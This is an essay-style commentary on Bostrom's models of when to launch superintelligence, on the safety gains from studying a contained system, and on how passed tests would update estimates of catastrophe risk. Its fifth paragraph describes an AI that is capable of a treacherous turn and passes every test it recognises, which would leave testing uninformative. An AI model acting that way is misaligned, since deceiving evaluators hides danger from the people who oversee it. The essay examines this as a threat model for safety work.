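Bostrom has softened the claim, but he still treats a failed launch as irreversible. In the simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), people choose between never launching superintelligence and launching it immediately, and failure kills everyone. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a patient who would otherwise die. If success raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of failure was below about 97%.

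That figure depends on counting only the interests of people now alive. In a note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left the perspective of minimising existential risk to future work, which might never get done. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Their dispute is about how large a gamble is worth taking and doesn't settle whether anyone could correct a failure.

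Bostrom's view has changed most on what people can learn before the launch. He expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable of full AGI exists, because researchers can then study that system in a restricted environment and increase its abilities slowly. He thinks the fastest safety progress would last for weeks or months, and that fairly fast progress might continue for about another year. He also lists missing the chance to learn from living with weaker AI as a possible drawback of a pause. In a footnote he accepts that there may be no single moment of launch, only a long series of advances and deployments, and says he keeps the single launch to simplify the model.

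In another of his models, developers test the system repeatedly. They start out thinking that its chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. The system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. One pass would therefore lower their average estimate of the risk to about 20%, and a second would lower it to about 12%, even if nobody had made the system safer in between.

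The calculation works only if dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. A system capable of a treacherous turn would pass every test it recognised, and if all dangerous systems did this, the average would stay at 50% however many tests were passed. Studying the finished system removes the gap in capability between the system people test and the one they launch, but not the difference in opportunity, because a system in a restricted environment still cannot take over the world.

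The windfall also takes time, which competitors may not allow. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, since the pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. So although a long lead makes a takeover harder to resist, it would also give a careful developer more time to prevent one. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months. That might be enough for the fastest part of the windfall, but the lead would probably end before the year of slower progress he expects afterward.
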